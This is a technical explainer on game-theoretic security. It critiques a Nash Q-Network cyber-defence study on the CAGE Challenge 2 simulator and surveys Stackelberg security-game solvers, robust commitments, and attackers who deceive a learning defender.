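1. The two policies play each other in many copies of the simulator at once. A mask sets the probability of any action that is currently impossible to zero.
2. The critic learns from the recorded rewards and observations.
3. At each sampled pair of observations, a solver computes the Nash equilibrium of the critic's matrix. Each policy then moves towards its own side of that equilibrium.

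The third phase measures the gap between a policy π and its equilibrium target σ by cross-entropy, −Σ σ(*a*) · log π(*a*), summed over the actions. For a given target, cross-entropy is smallest when π equals σ. In the zero-sum audit, the solver would return a target of auditing A with probability 0.8. A policy that audits A half the time has a cross-entropy of 0.69 against that target, and training can reduce this to 0.50 by raising the probability to 0.8.

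The policies are necessary because a defender cannot use the critic during a real intrusion. The critic's matrix depends on the attacker's observations, which are available only in a simulator. Once training ends, the defender uses only its own policy and observations.

### What the critic learns

In its target, the critic in the Nash Q-Network replaces the equilibrium value of the next state with the average value under the current policies:

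*y* = *r* + γ · Σ Σ π_B(*a*) · π_R(*b*) · Q(*s*′, *a*, *b*)

Here π_B is the defender's policy, π_R is the attacker's, and the sums run over all their actions. In the previous section's worked update, where the next state was the audit game, the target was −1 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −1.72. If the current defender audits each resource half the time and the current attacker always attacks A, the defender loses 2 on average in the audit game, and the target becomes −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8.

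The critic therefore estimates the value of the current policies when played against each other. The convergence proof for two-player zero-sum games, which *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) also cites, depends on equilibrium values in the target, so it does not cover the new update rule. If the players could see the full state, an equilibrium would still be a fixed point of the new procedure, because policies that already play the equilibrium produce the same target under either rule. Xie and colleagues do not prove that training reaches one.

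They chose the averaged target because equilibria can swing widely early in training. In a zero-sum matrix, a small change in the entries can make the equilibrium strategies jump, but the equilibrium value cannot change by more than the largest change in any entry. The greater danger is that an equilibrium may depend on entries for pairs of actions the critic has rarely seen, where its estimates may be badly wrong. An average over the current policies gives most weight to the pairs that the simulator has produced. This is a sensible engineering reason, but the paper includes no experiment comparing the two kinds of target.

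### CAGE Challenge 2

The test environment is CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition to build automated defenders for a small factory network simulated in the CybORG software. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the challenge and evaluates 16 of its 18 entries.

The network has five user machines, three enterprise servers, three operational hosts and an operational server that the factory depends on. The attacker begins with root access, meaning full control, on one user machine, and the defender can never remove it from that machine. To do serious damage, the attacker has to find other machines, scan them for services, exploit a weakness, raise its access to root, and use an action called Impact on the operational server.

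At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can monitor the whole network, analyse one machine closely, or place one of eight kinds of decoy service to slow the attacker down. Remove evicts an attacker who has broken into a machine but does not yet have root access. Restore also works against root access, but costs the defender a point each time. The other penalties at each step are:

- 0.1 for each host on which the attacker has root access, apart from the starting machine
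- 1 for each server on which the attacker has root access
- 10 for a successful Impact on the operational server

The best possible score is therefore zero.

The organisers supplied three scripted attackers. B-line is given the layout of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise when there is no attack.

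Many entrants used their knowledge of these attackers. Some of the strongest entries combined several defenders, each trained against a different script, with a selector that identified the attacker.

The simulator also has faults. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that some defender actions did not work as described, only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty, and the defender's observations missed some break-ins. They released a corrected version and a lightweight copy, MiniCAGE, which runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many simulations run in parallel.

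### Results against B-line

Xie and colleagues trained their defender and attacker for 1,000 epochs, or rounds of training. They then tested the defender against B-line alone for 200 epochs of 64 episodes, each 1,000 steps long. The final average reward was −5662.69 ± 4349.63, and the best value they report is −3665.44, at epoch 128.

The figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation across episodes. No episode in CAGE Challenge 2 can score above zero, so a spread this wide around a mean of −5,663 implies that the defender did fairly well in some episodes and lost far more than the average in others.

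B-line made an average of 107.1 successful impacts per episode, disrupting the operational server about once every nine steps. The count ranged from none in the defender's best episode to 539 in its worst. The paper's formula counts the attacker's successful Impact actions, and the defender cannot take that action in the challenge. The paper's text nevertheless credits the impacts to the defender and treats their steady rise during an episode as a sign of "growing offensive effectiveness". Because the count rises in nearly a straight line, the defender was no better at preventing impacts late in an episode than early on.

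The defender's choice of actions fits this reading. The defender starts by placing decoys, then moves to Restore and Analyse, which clean up and find compromises that have already happened. B-line made far fewer than 1,000 impacts per episode, so the defence may have slowed it considerably, but the paper reports no run with an inactive defender for comparison.

The training curve is also hard to interpret. The defender's average reward rose by about 3.8 points per epoch against an attacker that was learning too. Since the game is zero-sum, the attacker's reward fell by the same amount. The curve would look the same whether the defender became strong or the attacker learned badly.

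### Is the defence robust?

Xie and colleagues describe the resulting strategies as "robust to the range of possible advanced threats" and conclude that their policies consistently outperform a heuristic baseline. The experiments do not support either claim. The paper gives no score for any other defender, including the heuristic baseline. It also reports no exploitability figure and no tests against Meander or an attacker trained to beat the finished defence.

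The defence's worst-case loss in that simulator is at least its average loss to B-line, about 5,663, because an attacker could always copy B-line. Calculating exploitability would also require the worst-case loss of the best possible defence, which the paper does not estimate. The paper also does not train a new attacker against the frozen defence, although this is feasible because MiniCAGE can be used to train attackers as well as defenders.

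Published scores from the challenge give some sense of scale if episode lengths are taken into account. The ranges in the table for the two challenge entries are 95 per cent confidence intervals from Kiely and colleagues. Both entries use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, but one combines several trained policies and the other uses a single policy.

| Defender against B-line | Steps per episode | Total reward | Average per step |
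|---|---|---|---|
| Combined PPO entry | 30 | −3.59 to −3.36 | −0.12 |
| Combined PPO entry | 50 | −6.05 to −5.65 | −0.12 |
| Combined PPO entry | 100 | −11.78 to −11.01 | −0.11 |
| Single PPO entry | 100 | −31.26 to −29.12 | −0.30 |
| Nash Q-Network | 1,000 | −5,662.69 | −5.66 |

The Nash Q-Network lost about 50 times as much per step as the combined entry and 19 times as much as the single one. Episode length alone seems unlikely to explain this gap, because the combined entry's loss per step barely changed between 30 and 100 steps. But nobody can tell from these figures how the combined entry would have done over 1,000 steps, where a single lapse could give the attacker control for much longer. The challenge entrants also had the advantage of being able to train directly against B-line.

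The scoring may differ as well. At the challenge's published penalties, 107.1 impacts account for about 1,071 of the points lost, which leaves roughly 4,590 points, or 4.6 per step, for root access and Restore. A defender would lose only 4.7 points per step if the attacker had root access on every machine in the network. B-line heads straight for one server and does not need to take over the others, so the reported total is hard to reconcile with the published formula. Xie and colleagues say they used a further developed version of CybORG, and their list of defender actions includes Block, which Kiely and colleagues' description of the challenge does not include. They don't give their own penalties. The defenders therefore can't be ranked reliably from this comparison, but it gives no evidence that the Nash Q-Network is a strong one.

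### An equilibrium that neither side can play

Partial observation causes a problem that better training would not remove. The solver computes an equilibrium for each pair of observations, as if each side could see both. But each policy then has to imitate its half of that equilibrium using only its own side's observation.

A variant of the audit game shows what can go wrong. Suppose resource B is always worth 1 to the attacker, while resource A is worth 4 on the half of days when it contains a password and 1 on the other days. Only the attacker can tell which kind of day it is. As before, the game is zero-sum and an attack succeeds only if the defender is auditing the other resource.

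The critic receives the attacker's observation, so it can produce the correct matrix for each day. The equilibrium is to audit A with probability 0.8 on days when A contains the password and 0.5 on other days. The defender's policy has the same input on both kinds of day, so it outputs the same probability on both. The average of the two targets minimises cross-entropy, so the policy learns to audit A with probability 0.65.

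| Probability of auditing A | Worst loss with password | Worst loss without password | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65, learned by imitation | 1.4 | 0.65 | 1.025 |
| 0.8, best single choice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An attacker who best-responds targets A on password days and B on other days, and the defender loses 1.025 on average. The defender could have limited the average loss to 0.8 by auditing A with probability 0.8 every day. The learned defence therefore has an exploitability of 0.225, even though the critic, the solver and the imitation step all worked perfectly.

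The attacker's learned policy fails too. On password days, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to target A with probability 0.2, which makes sense against a defender who audits A 80 per cent of the time. When the defender audits A only 65 per cent of the time, the attacker does better by always targeting A. The two learned policies are therefore not best responses to each other.

To find the right answer, the defender has to choose one audit probability for both kinds of day, weighing the loss on each. In game theory, both kinds of day belong to the same information state. A network defender faces the same problem when the logs look equally quiet whether nothing is happening or an intruder has avoided detection. Averaging the best replies to the two situations generally does not give the best reply when the defender cannot tell which one holds.

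The policies in the Nash Q-Network also depend only on the current observation, while an information state can include everything a player has seen so far. Unless the observation records earlier alerts, a defender who has seen three suspicious scans has to act the same way as one who has seen a single scan.

Xie and colleagues present the separation of policies from the critic as an answer to partial observability. It does produce a defender that can act without the attacker's observations. The averaged target also helps, because it values the next state under policies that each use only their own side's observations, whereas equilibrium values would assume that both sides could see everything from then on. An action such as Analyse can therefore earn credit for improving what the defender knows later. But the choice of action in the current state still comes from an equilibrium in which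 nothing is hidden.

### The move to bidding games

*DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026), the group's next system, keeps the same division but replaces the cyber simulation with a five-turn bidding game. Each player starts with a budget, and the highest bidder wins each turn and pays its bid. The critic takes every player's remaining budget as input, while each policy has only its own budget and the public record of earlier bids. A solver again computes equilibria from the critic's payoffs, and the policies learn to imitate them, so hidden budgets can cause the same averaging error as the hidden password.

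The critic in this system learns only the immediate reward, which is 1 for winning the current turn and 0 otherwise. It has no term for future value, so the stage game ignores how a bid reduces the budget for later turns. Bidding the whole remaining budget can never lower a player's chance of winning the current turn, and the payoffs don't reward saving any of it for the other four turns. The paper treats high spending as a sign of effective bidding, but these payoffs would encourage high spending anyway.

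The bidding experiments are more informative about training time. With four players, a critic that represents all their joint actions took about 20 hours to train for 87 epochs. A simpler version, which treats the game as a set of two-player contests and averages the resulting strategies, completed 200 epochs in about 40 minutes. It reached a similar prediction error on its own easier task, but it cannot represent payoffs that depend on what two opponents do together. The evaluation measures prediction error, training time, spending and how concentrated the players' bids are, but not exploitability.

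## How Stackelberg solvers choose a defence the attacker can observe

Nash Q-learning approaches an equilibrium by playing both sides of a game many times. A Stackelberg solver instead calculates the defender's best commitment directly from a written description of the game, including what each outcome is worth to the attacker. This is easy for a small game with one kind of attacker, but becomes harder with several kinds of attacker, many guards to schedule, or many steps.

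### A game in which commitment pays

The defender chooses U or D and the attacker chooses L or R. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

This is the earlier Up and Down game with one point added to each of the defender's payoffs, so the same reasoning applies. The defender gets 2 if both sides move at once and 3 if it commits to D.

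The defender does better still by committing to a mixture. If the defender plays U with probability *p*, the attacker expects *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so it chooses R as long as *p* is below one half. The defender then gets 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*. Above one half, the attacker switches to L and the defender gets 1 + *p*. The best commitment is therefore *p* = 0.5, which gives the defender 3.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour.

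### One linear program for each attacker action

The defender's payoff jumps at the point where the attacker changes its reply, so a single linear program cannot represent it. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that solves one linear program for each attacker action. Each program finds the defender's best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response for the attacker. The method then keeps the strategy with the highest payoff for the defender.

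The example needs two programs. Let *u* and *d* be the probabilities of U and D.

- Program for L: maximise 2*u* + *d*, subject to *u* ≥ *d*, *u* + *d* = 1, *u* ≥ 0 and *d* ≥ 0.
- Program for R: maximise 4*u* + 3*d*, subject to *d* ≥ *u*, *u* + *d* = 1, *u* ≥ 0 and *d* ≥ 0.

The attacker's expected payoff is *u* from L and *d* from R, so the first constraint in each program ensures that the chosen action is at least as good for the attacker as the other one. The solution for L is *u* = 1, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. The solution for R is *u* = *d* = 0.5, which gives the defender a payoff of 3.5, so the solver keeps this one.

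In a larger game, let *x_i* be the probability of defender action *i*, and let R(*i*, *j*) and C(*i*, *j*) be the defender's and the attacker's payoffs when the attacker plays *j*. The program for action *j* is then:

maximise Σ *x_i* · R(*i*, *j*), subject to Σ *x_i* · C(*i*, *j*) ≥ Σ *x_i* · C(*i*, *k*) for every other attacker action *k*

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The solver skips any program that has no solution. This can happen because no commitment can make the attacker choose an action that always leaves it worse off than another would.

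The solver runs one linear program per attacker action, each with one variable per defender action, so the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game is PPAD-complete. The solver also avoids having to choose among equilibria, because the game has a single best payoff for the defender. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala add in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that we can't expect a method simpler than linear programming, because the zero-sum case is already equivalent to it.

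Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard with three players, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. After the defender commits, the other players still play a game against each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. With one follower, solving a set of linear programs still gives the best commitment. With two followers, the problem is NP-hard even if the leader has only one action and so chooses only the payments.

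### Several attacker types

A defender often doesn't know which of several attacker types it faces. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender knows each type's payoffs and probability, and must choose one mixed strategy for all of them.

Suppose the game above has a second attacker type, which gets 4 instead of 1 when it plays L against U. All other payoffs are the same. The second type expects 4*p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so it chooses R only if *p* is at most 0.2. Let *s* be the probability that the attacker is of the second type.

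| First type's reply | Second type's reply | Best *p* | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| R | L | 0.5 | 3.5 − 2*s* |
| L | L | 1 | 2 |
| L | R | impossible | – |

If *s* is below 0.15, the defender does best to play *p* = 0.5 and accept the bad result against the second type. If *s* is above 0.15, the defender should lower *p* to 0.2 so that both types choose R.

Solving one program per reply now means solving one for each row of this table. With *m* actions and *t* types, the table has *m*^*t* rows, so four actions and 14 types give about 268 million. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-hard too. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, cites a later result that no polynomial-time algorithm can always get reasonably close to the best payoff unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

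Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, replaced the long list of programs with a single mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their algorithm is called DOBSS. For each attacker type, it has a variable *q_j* that equals 1 if the type chooses action *j* and 0 if it does not, and a variable *a* for the highest payoff the type can expect. The following constraint ties them together for every action *j*, where M is a very large number:

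0 ≤ *a* − Σ *x_i* · C(*i*, *j*) ≤ (1 − *q_j*) · M

The left half makes *a* at least as large as the payoff from every action. The right half has no effect on actions the type doesn't choose, because M is large. For the chosen action the right side is zero, so its payoff must equal *a*, which makes it a best response. In the example at *p* = 0.5, the second type expects 2 from L and 0.5 from R. If the program set *q* to 1 for R, *a* would have to equal 0.5, but the constraint for L requires *a* to be at least 2, so the program can only assign L to this type.

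Each type has its own *q*, *a* and payoff tables, while all types face the same *x*. The program maximises the defender's average payoff, weighted by the probability of each type. This average contains products of *x_i* and *q_j*, which are not linear, so DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable and adds constraints that keep the new variables consistent across types. A standard solver can then solve the program.

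DOBSS achieves this saving by treating the types separately. It needs *m* × *t* whole-number variables, or 56 with four actions and 14 types. These variables can still take *m*^*t* combinations of values, so the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of types. However, the solver can discard large groups of combinations once it proves that none of them beats the best strategy found so far.

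Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on a game in which a security robot patrols two houses in some order and a robber picks one house to rob. With two houses and 14 robber types, the older method took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older method could handle only five types within a 30-minute limit, while DOBSS handled all 14 within 400 seconds. With seven houses, though, nearly all DOBSS runs with more than eight types exceeded 30 minutes on their desktop computer.

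They also compared the defender's payoff from the best commitment with its payoff from the best Nash equilibrium. The two were equal in games with two or three houses, but with four houses the equilibrium payoff was almost 8 per cent lower on average. The games used randomly varied payoffs from an invented scenario, so the results give only a rough idea of how much commitment helps in practice.

#### Signals to each type

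A defender can handle different attacker types more easily if it can send each type a different message about the action it has drawn. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a large firm with one research team wants to keep a start-up out of its market. The start-up makes product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45. It stays out if the team spends enough time on the same product, which means at least two thirds of its time for product 1 or half for product 2. The team cannot meet both thresholds, so the firm deters the start-up only if it makes product 1, and succeeds with probability 0.55.

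With signals, the firm can split the team's time evenly. That is enough to deter a start-up that makes product 2, so the firm gives it no useful information. To a start-up that makes product 1, the firm sends a warning whenever the team is on product 1 and half of the time when it is on product 2. Two thirds of the warnings are then true, which is just enough to keep that start-up out, and it receives one three quarters of the time. The firm now succeeds with probability 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45, or about 0.86. (The paper prints 0.875, which gives both kinds of start-up equal weight.)

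A linear program can find the best signals and strategy in polynomial time when the payoff tables are small enough to write out. The sender must be able to direct each signal at the right type. Signals bring no benefit in zero-sum games, where any information helps the attacker.

### Covering many targets

Security games often have too many defender actions to list. Dog teams at Los Angeles airport could be assigned to terminals in roughly 800 ways, but larger problems have far more combinations. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of ten guards and 100 targets, which allow 1.7 × 10^13 assignments. A linear program with one variable for each assignment would be far too large.

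They solve this by working with coverage probabilities instead. They assume that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard covers it, so each target can be described by four numbers. In one of their examples, an attack on a covered target gives the defender a payoff of 5 and the attacker −10, while an attack on an uncovered target gives them −20 and 30. If a guard covers the target with probability *c*, the defender's expected payoff is 5*c* − 20(1 − *c*) and the attacker's is −10*c* + 30(1 − *c*). At *c* = 0.5, these are −7.5 and 10.

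*Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) reduces the defender's choice to one small linear program per target. When all guards are alike, the program for a given target chooses the probability of guarding each target to maximise the defender's expected payoff from an attack on the given one. The attacker must not expect a higher payoff from any other target, and the probabilities must add up to no more than the number of guards. For 100 targets, there are 100 programs with 100 variables each.

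The result is a list of probabilities, but guards need a schedule. Suppose two guards must cover three targets with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Drawing each guard's post separately would sometimes send both to the same place. The defender can instead draw a pair of targets:

| Targets covered | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 |

Target 1 then has a guard with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the other two probabilities also match. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a list of assignments exists whenever each guard covers one target at a time, even if some guards can cover only certain targets. An algorithm can find the list in polynomial time.

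The guarantee fails when one guard covers several targets together, as an air marshal does by flying out on one flight and back on another. In an example based on one by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, flights 1 and 2 go out and flights 3 and 4 return. One marshal can take flights 1 and 3 or flights 2 and 4, and another can take 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If each marshal takes each of their two trips half the time, the coverage probabilities add up to 1 for every flight, so the program counts every flight as fully protected. But whichever trips they take, both marshals are on one of the flights and another flight has nobody, so the true coverage averages 0.75.

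Finding the best commitment is NP-hard when air marshals differ in the trips they can take. This holds even in zero-sum games, so the difficulty comes from scheduling rather than from predicting the attacker. If every marshal can take every trip and each trip has at most two flights, a polynomial-time method can find the best commitment.

Details like these determine how far solvers scale. Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld give an algorithm for identical guards who always stop an attack on a target they cover. For *n* targets, its running time grows as *n* log *n*, about as fast as sorting a list. But for scheduling air marshals, *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) reports that the best exact solver of the time handled up to 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day. It therefore uses approximate solutions for zero-sum games.

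The coverage method assumes that protecting one target doesn't change what an attack on another is worth. This assumption can fail in computer networks, where an intruder can use one compromised machine to reach the next. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) models this as a failure that spreads from one machine to others with given probabilities. The solver then has to estimate the damage from each possible starting point as well as the chance of stopping the first attack.

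### Commitment in games of many steps

In a zero-sum Markov game, the defender's equilibrium strategy is also its best commitment, so minimax-Q already finds it. General-sum games are harder because a commitment about a later state can change what the attacker does earlier. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, give an example with two states. In the first, the attacker can stop, which pays it 1 and the defender nothing, or it can go on to the second. In a version with round numbers and no discounting, the second state has these payoffs, with the defender's first:

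| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

If the second state were the whole game, the defender would commit to U, the attacker would answer with L, and the defender would get 2. In the full game, the same commitment makes the attacker stop in the first state, because going on would give it only 0.1, and the defender gets nothing. Mixing U and D does not help, because to make going on worth at least 1 to the attacker, the defender must play D so often that the attacker answers with R, which gives the defender nothing.

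The defender can solve the problem with a signal. When play reaches the second state, the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between U and D and tells the attacker the result. The attacker answers U with L and D with R, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05. This is more than it gets by stopping, so it continues, and the defender gets 1 on average.

A solver therefore cannot settle the last state first and treat its value as fixed, as Shapley's method does. It has to track every pair of payoffs the two sides could get from each state, because the defender may have to accept a worse payoff in a state to get the attacker to go there.

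A defender who remembers the attacker's past moves can commit to punishing some of them, and the attacker will take this into account. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard if the defender's strategy depends only on the current state or on a fixed number of recent steps, whether or not the defender can send signals. It is also NP-hard if the defender has unlimited memory but cannot send signals.

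When the defender has unlimited memory and can send signals, an algorithm adapted from one for correlated equilibria can approximate the best strategy to commit to as closely as the user wants in polynomial time. Because the solution is approximate, the attacker may still gain slightly by ignoring the recommended action. In tests on random games, most of them with five states, running time grew in proportion to the number of states and joint actions. In the same tests, the extra benefit of commitment over simply being allowed to pick the equilibrium shrank as the players gave more weight to the future, because they could then enforce agreements by threatening to retaliate later.

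These games assume that both sides always know the current state, but in a real intrusion the defender doesn't. Letchford's dissertation also covers games represented as trees of moves, and gives polynomial-time algorithms for four classes of them, all without chance events. Adding chance events or hiding some of the moves makes the problem NP-hard.

### Keeping to the commitment

Commitment helps the defender only if the attacker believes it. In the first game, a defender who is believed when promising an even mix gets 3.5 by keeping the promise and 4 by playing U instead, but a defender whom the attacker doesn't trust gets only 2.

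Xu and colleagues justify the assumption by the leader's ability to move first and, for signals, by its reputation. A leader that meets one follower after another has a reason to be truthful, because later followers can learn how well its past signals matched its actions. The same argument applies to the strategy itself. If the defender in the first game cheats once, it gains 0.5, but it loses 1.5 in every later round if attackers then stop trusting it. In that case, cheating lowers its total discounted payoff when the discount factor is above 0.25.

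This calculation assumes that attackers notice at once, which is unlikely. A defender who plays U today may just be following an even mix, and only a long record can show that it plays U too often. Reputation therefore gives little protection against an attacker who has just arrived, or one who needs to succeed only once. A defender can reduce the temptation by letting a computer draw the schedule and requiring staff to follow it, as deployed patrol systems aim to do. If supervisors regularly change the schedule, the attacker learns the resulting frequencies, which may no longer be the best.

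### What the attacker has to see

The attacker must also learn the right amount. The first game has a different best defence for each of three assumptions about what the attacker sees before it replies:

| What the attacker sees | Best defence | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always U | 2 |
| The probabilities of U and D | U and D equally often | 3.5 |
| The action drawn that day | Always D | 3 |

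An attacker who sees each day's action responds to U with L and to D with R. Mixing evenly would then give the defender an average payoff of only 2.5. The defender does best in this game when the attacker knows the exact probabilities and nothing more, so the defender would gain by publishing them if the attacker believed the announcement.

Without such an announcement, the attacker has to estimate the probabilities by watching. This is risky because the best commitment often lies exactly where the attacker changes its reply. Suppose the attacker watches for nine days and then answers whichever action it saw more often. Its estimate will sometimes be on the wrong side of one half:

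| Probability of U | Chance that the attacker plays L | Defender's average payoff | Payoff if the attacker knows the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.50 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 27% | 2.87 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 3.10 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 3.16 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 3.0 |

The strategy that is best against a fully informed attacker does worst here. Playing U only 20 per cent of the time earns the defender 0.3 less than that strategy against a fully informed attacker, but 0.66 more against the one who watched for nine days. The longer the attacker watches, the closer to one half the defender can safely set the probability of U. Mistakes about the attacker's payoffs can move the switching point in the same way.

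The defender may not know whether the attacker is watching. If an attacker who sees nothing expects U and plays L, an even mix gives the defender a payoff of 1.5 against that attacker and 3.5 against one who knows the probabilities. Always playing U gives 2 against both. The even mix therefore has a higher average payoff if the probability that the attacker is watching is above 0.25.

In many security games, the defender can use a Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues prove that every Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if an attacker strikes one target and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The general-sum audit is an example, because the defender's best commitment approaches the equilibrium probability of 0.8.

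## Defending when the attacker's goals are unknown or disguised

The solvers in the previous section need the attacker's payoffs, or at least a list of attacker types with the payoffs and probability of each. A defender can only estimate these numbers, and a small error can leave it worse off than if it had not committed. In the U/D game from that section, a defender who plays U with probability *p* gets 3 + *p* if the attacker answers with R and 1 + *p* if it answers with L. The attacker expects 1 − *p* from R and *p* from L, so the best commitment is an even mix, which gives the defender 3.5 as long as the attacker answers with R. But if the attacker's true payoff from answering D with R is 0.9 instead of 1, it expects 0.5 from L and 0.45 from R against the even mix. It therefore plays L, and the defender gets 1.5, less than the 2 it would have got without commitment. If the defender instead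 plays U with probability 0.45, the attacker expects 0.495 from R and 0.45 from L, so it plays R and the defender gets 3.45.

### Commitments with a safety margin

A defender can build in such a margin by making a robust commitment, which means setting a range for each of the attacker's payoffs and choosing the strategy with the best worst-case result within those ranges. Joshua Letchford and colleagues studied this approach in 2009, as did Christopher Kiekintveld and colleagues in 2013.

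In the U/D game, suppose each of the attacker's four payoffs could be wrong by up to *e* in either direction. If the defender plays U with probability *p*, R is worth at least 1 − *p* − *e* to the attacker and L is worth at most *p* + *e*. The defender can therefore be sure the attacker will choose R as long as *p* is at most 0.5 − *e*, assuming as before that ties are broken in the defender's favour.

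| Possible error in each payoff | Robust probability of U | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| More than 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The margin reduces the defender's payoff only slightly while the errors are small. Once the errors can exceed 0.5, no mixture guarantees that the attacker plays R, and the defender does best to assume the attacker will play L and always play U.

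*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) defines a version that needs no range for each payoff. The attacker may choose any action whose expected payoff is less than δ below that of its best response, and the defender assumes it picks the most harmful of these. In the U/D game, the defender then plays U with probability (1 − δ)/2 and gets 3.5 − δ/2. An error of *e* in every payoff can change the difference between L and R by 2*e*, so setting δ = 2*e* gives the same commitments as in the table.

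This definition covers an attacker whose payoffs the defender has misjudged, an attacker who has misread the defender's probabilities, and one who chooses badly. Gan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists for every positive δ. Under a mild technical condition, the defender's payoff changes smoothly when δ is small and approaches the ordinary Stackelberg payoff as δ shrinks to zero, so a defender who chooses a small margin loses only a little payoff.

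A robust commitment is harder to compute than an ordinary one, though, because even approximating it to high accuracy is NP-hard. The paper gives an approximation algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

Two other papers extend robust commitment to larger settings. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) applies it to games with several moves, including those where the opponent plans only a few moves ahead. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, consider several defenders who protect different targets. They point out that a slight change in the attacker's payoffs can dramatically change the defenders' payoffs in earlier solutions, and they construct approximate equilibria that withstand such changes.

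### Learning the attacker's payoffs from its choices

A defender who meets the same attacker repeatedly can narrow the ranges by experiment. Suppose the only unknown in the U/D game is *v*, the attacker's payoff from answering D with R, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The attacker switches from R to L when the probability of U passes *v*/(1 + *v*), so the switching point lies between 0.333 and 0.6. Without further information, the robust commitment is to play U with probability 0.333, which guarantees the defender a payoff of 3.33.

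To narrow the range, the defender can commit to its midpoint, about 0.467, and watch the attacker's reply. The switching point is at or above 0.467 if the attacker plays R, and at or below it if the attacker plays L. Each trial halves the range, so five trials reduce its width from 0.267 to about 0.008. If *v* is 0.9, the defender ends up close to the true switching point of 0.474 and earns about 3.47.

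This works only if the attacker answers honestly. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies followers who mislead a leader that is trying to learn their payoffs. In this example, an attacker with *v* = 0.9 can answer L in every trial, as an attacker with *v* = 0.5 would. The defender then settles on a probability of 0.333. The attacker now plays R and gets 0.6, compared with the 0.47 or so it would have got by answering honestly. The defender gets 3.33, which it could have guaranteed without running any trials.

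### Attackers who imitate another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu et al., 2019) analyses this kind of deception when the attacker belongs to one of several known types. In its example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher chooses one to attack. The poacher's payoffs depend on black-market prices, which make the poacher type A or type B with equal probability, and only the poacher knows which.

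| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Defender | Poacher A | Poacher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the defender's best commitment is to patrol area 1 with probability 0.75. The poacher then expects a payoff of 0 from either area and attacks area 1, because ties go in the defender's favour. This gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.5. Against type B, the best commitment is to patrol each area half the time, which gives the defender 0.

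If the defender patrols area 1 with probability 0.6, an honest type A would attack area 1 and an honest type B would attack area 2, so the defender could tell them apart. But type A does better by imitating type B. The defender then patrols evenly, and type A attacks area 1 for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The defender's payoff is 0 against both types, compared with an average of 0.25 if the poachers had been honest.

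#### A menu of commitments

In the model that Gan and colleagues propose, the defender plans for imitation from the start:

1. The defender announces a menu, which lists a mixed strategy for each attacker type and the action that this type should take in response. That action must be a best response for the type.
2. The attacker chooses which type to imitate. It can report a type directly or behave like that type while the defender learns.
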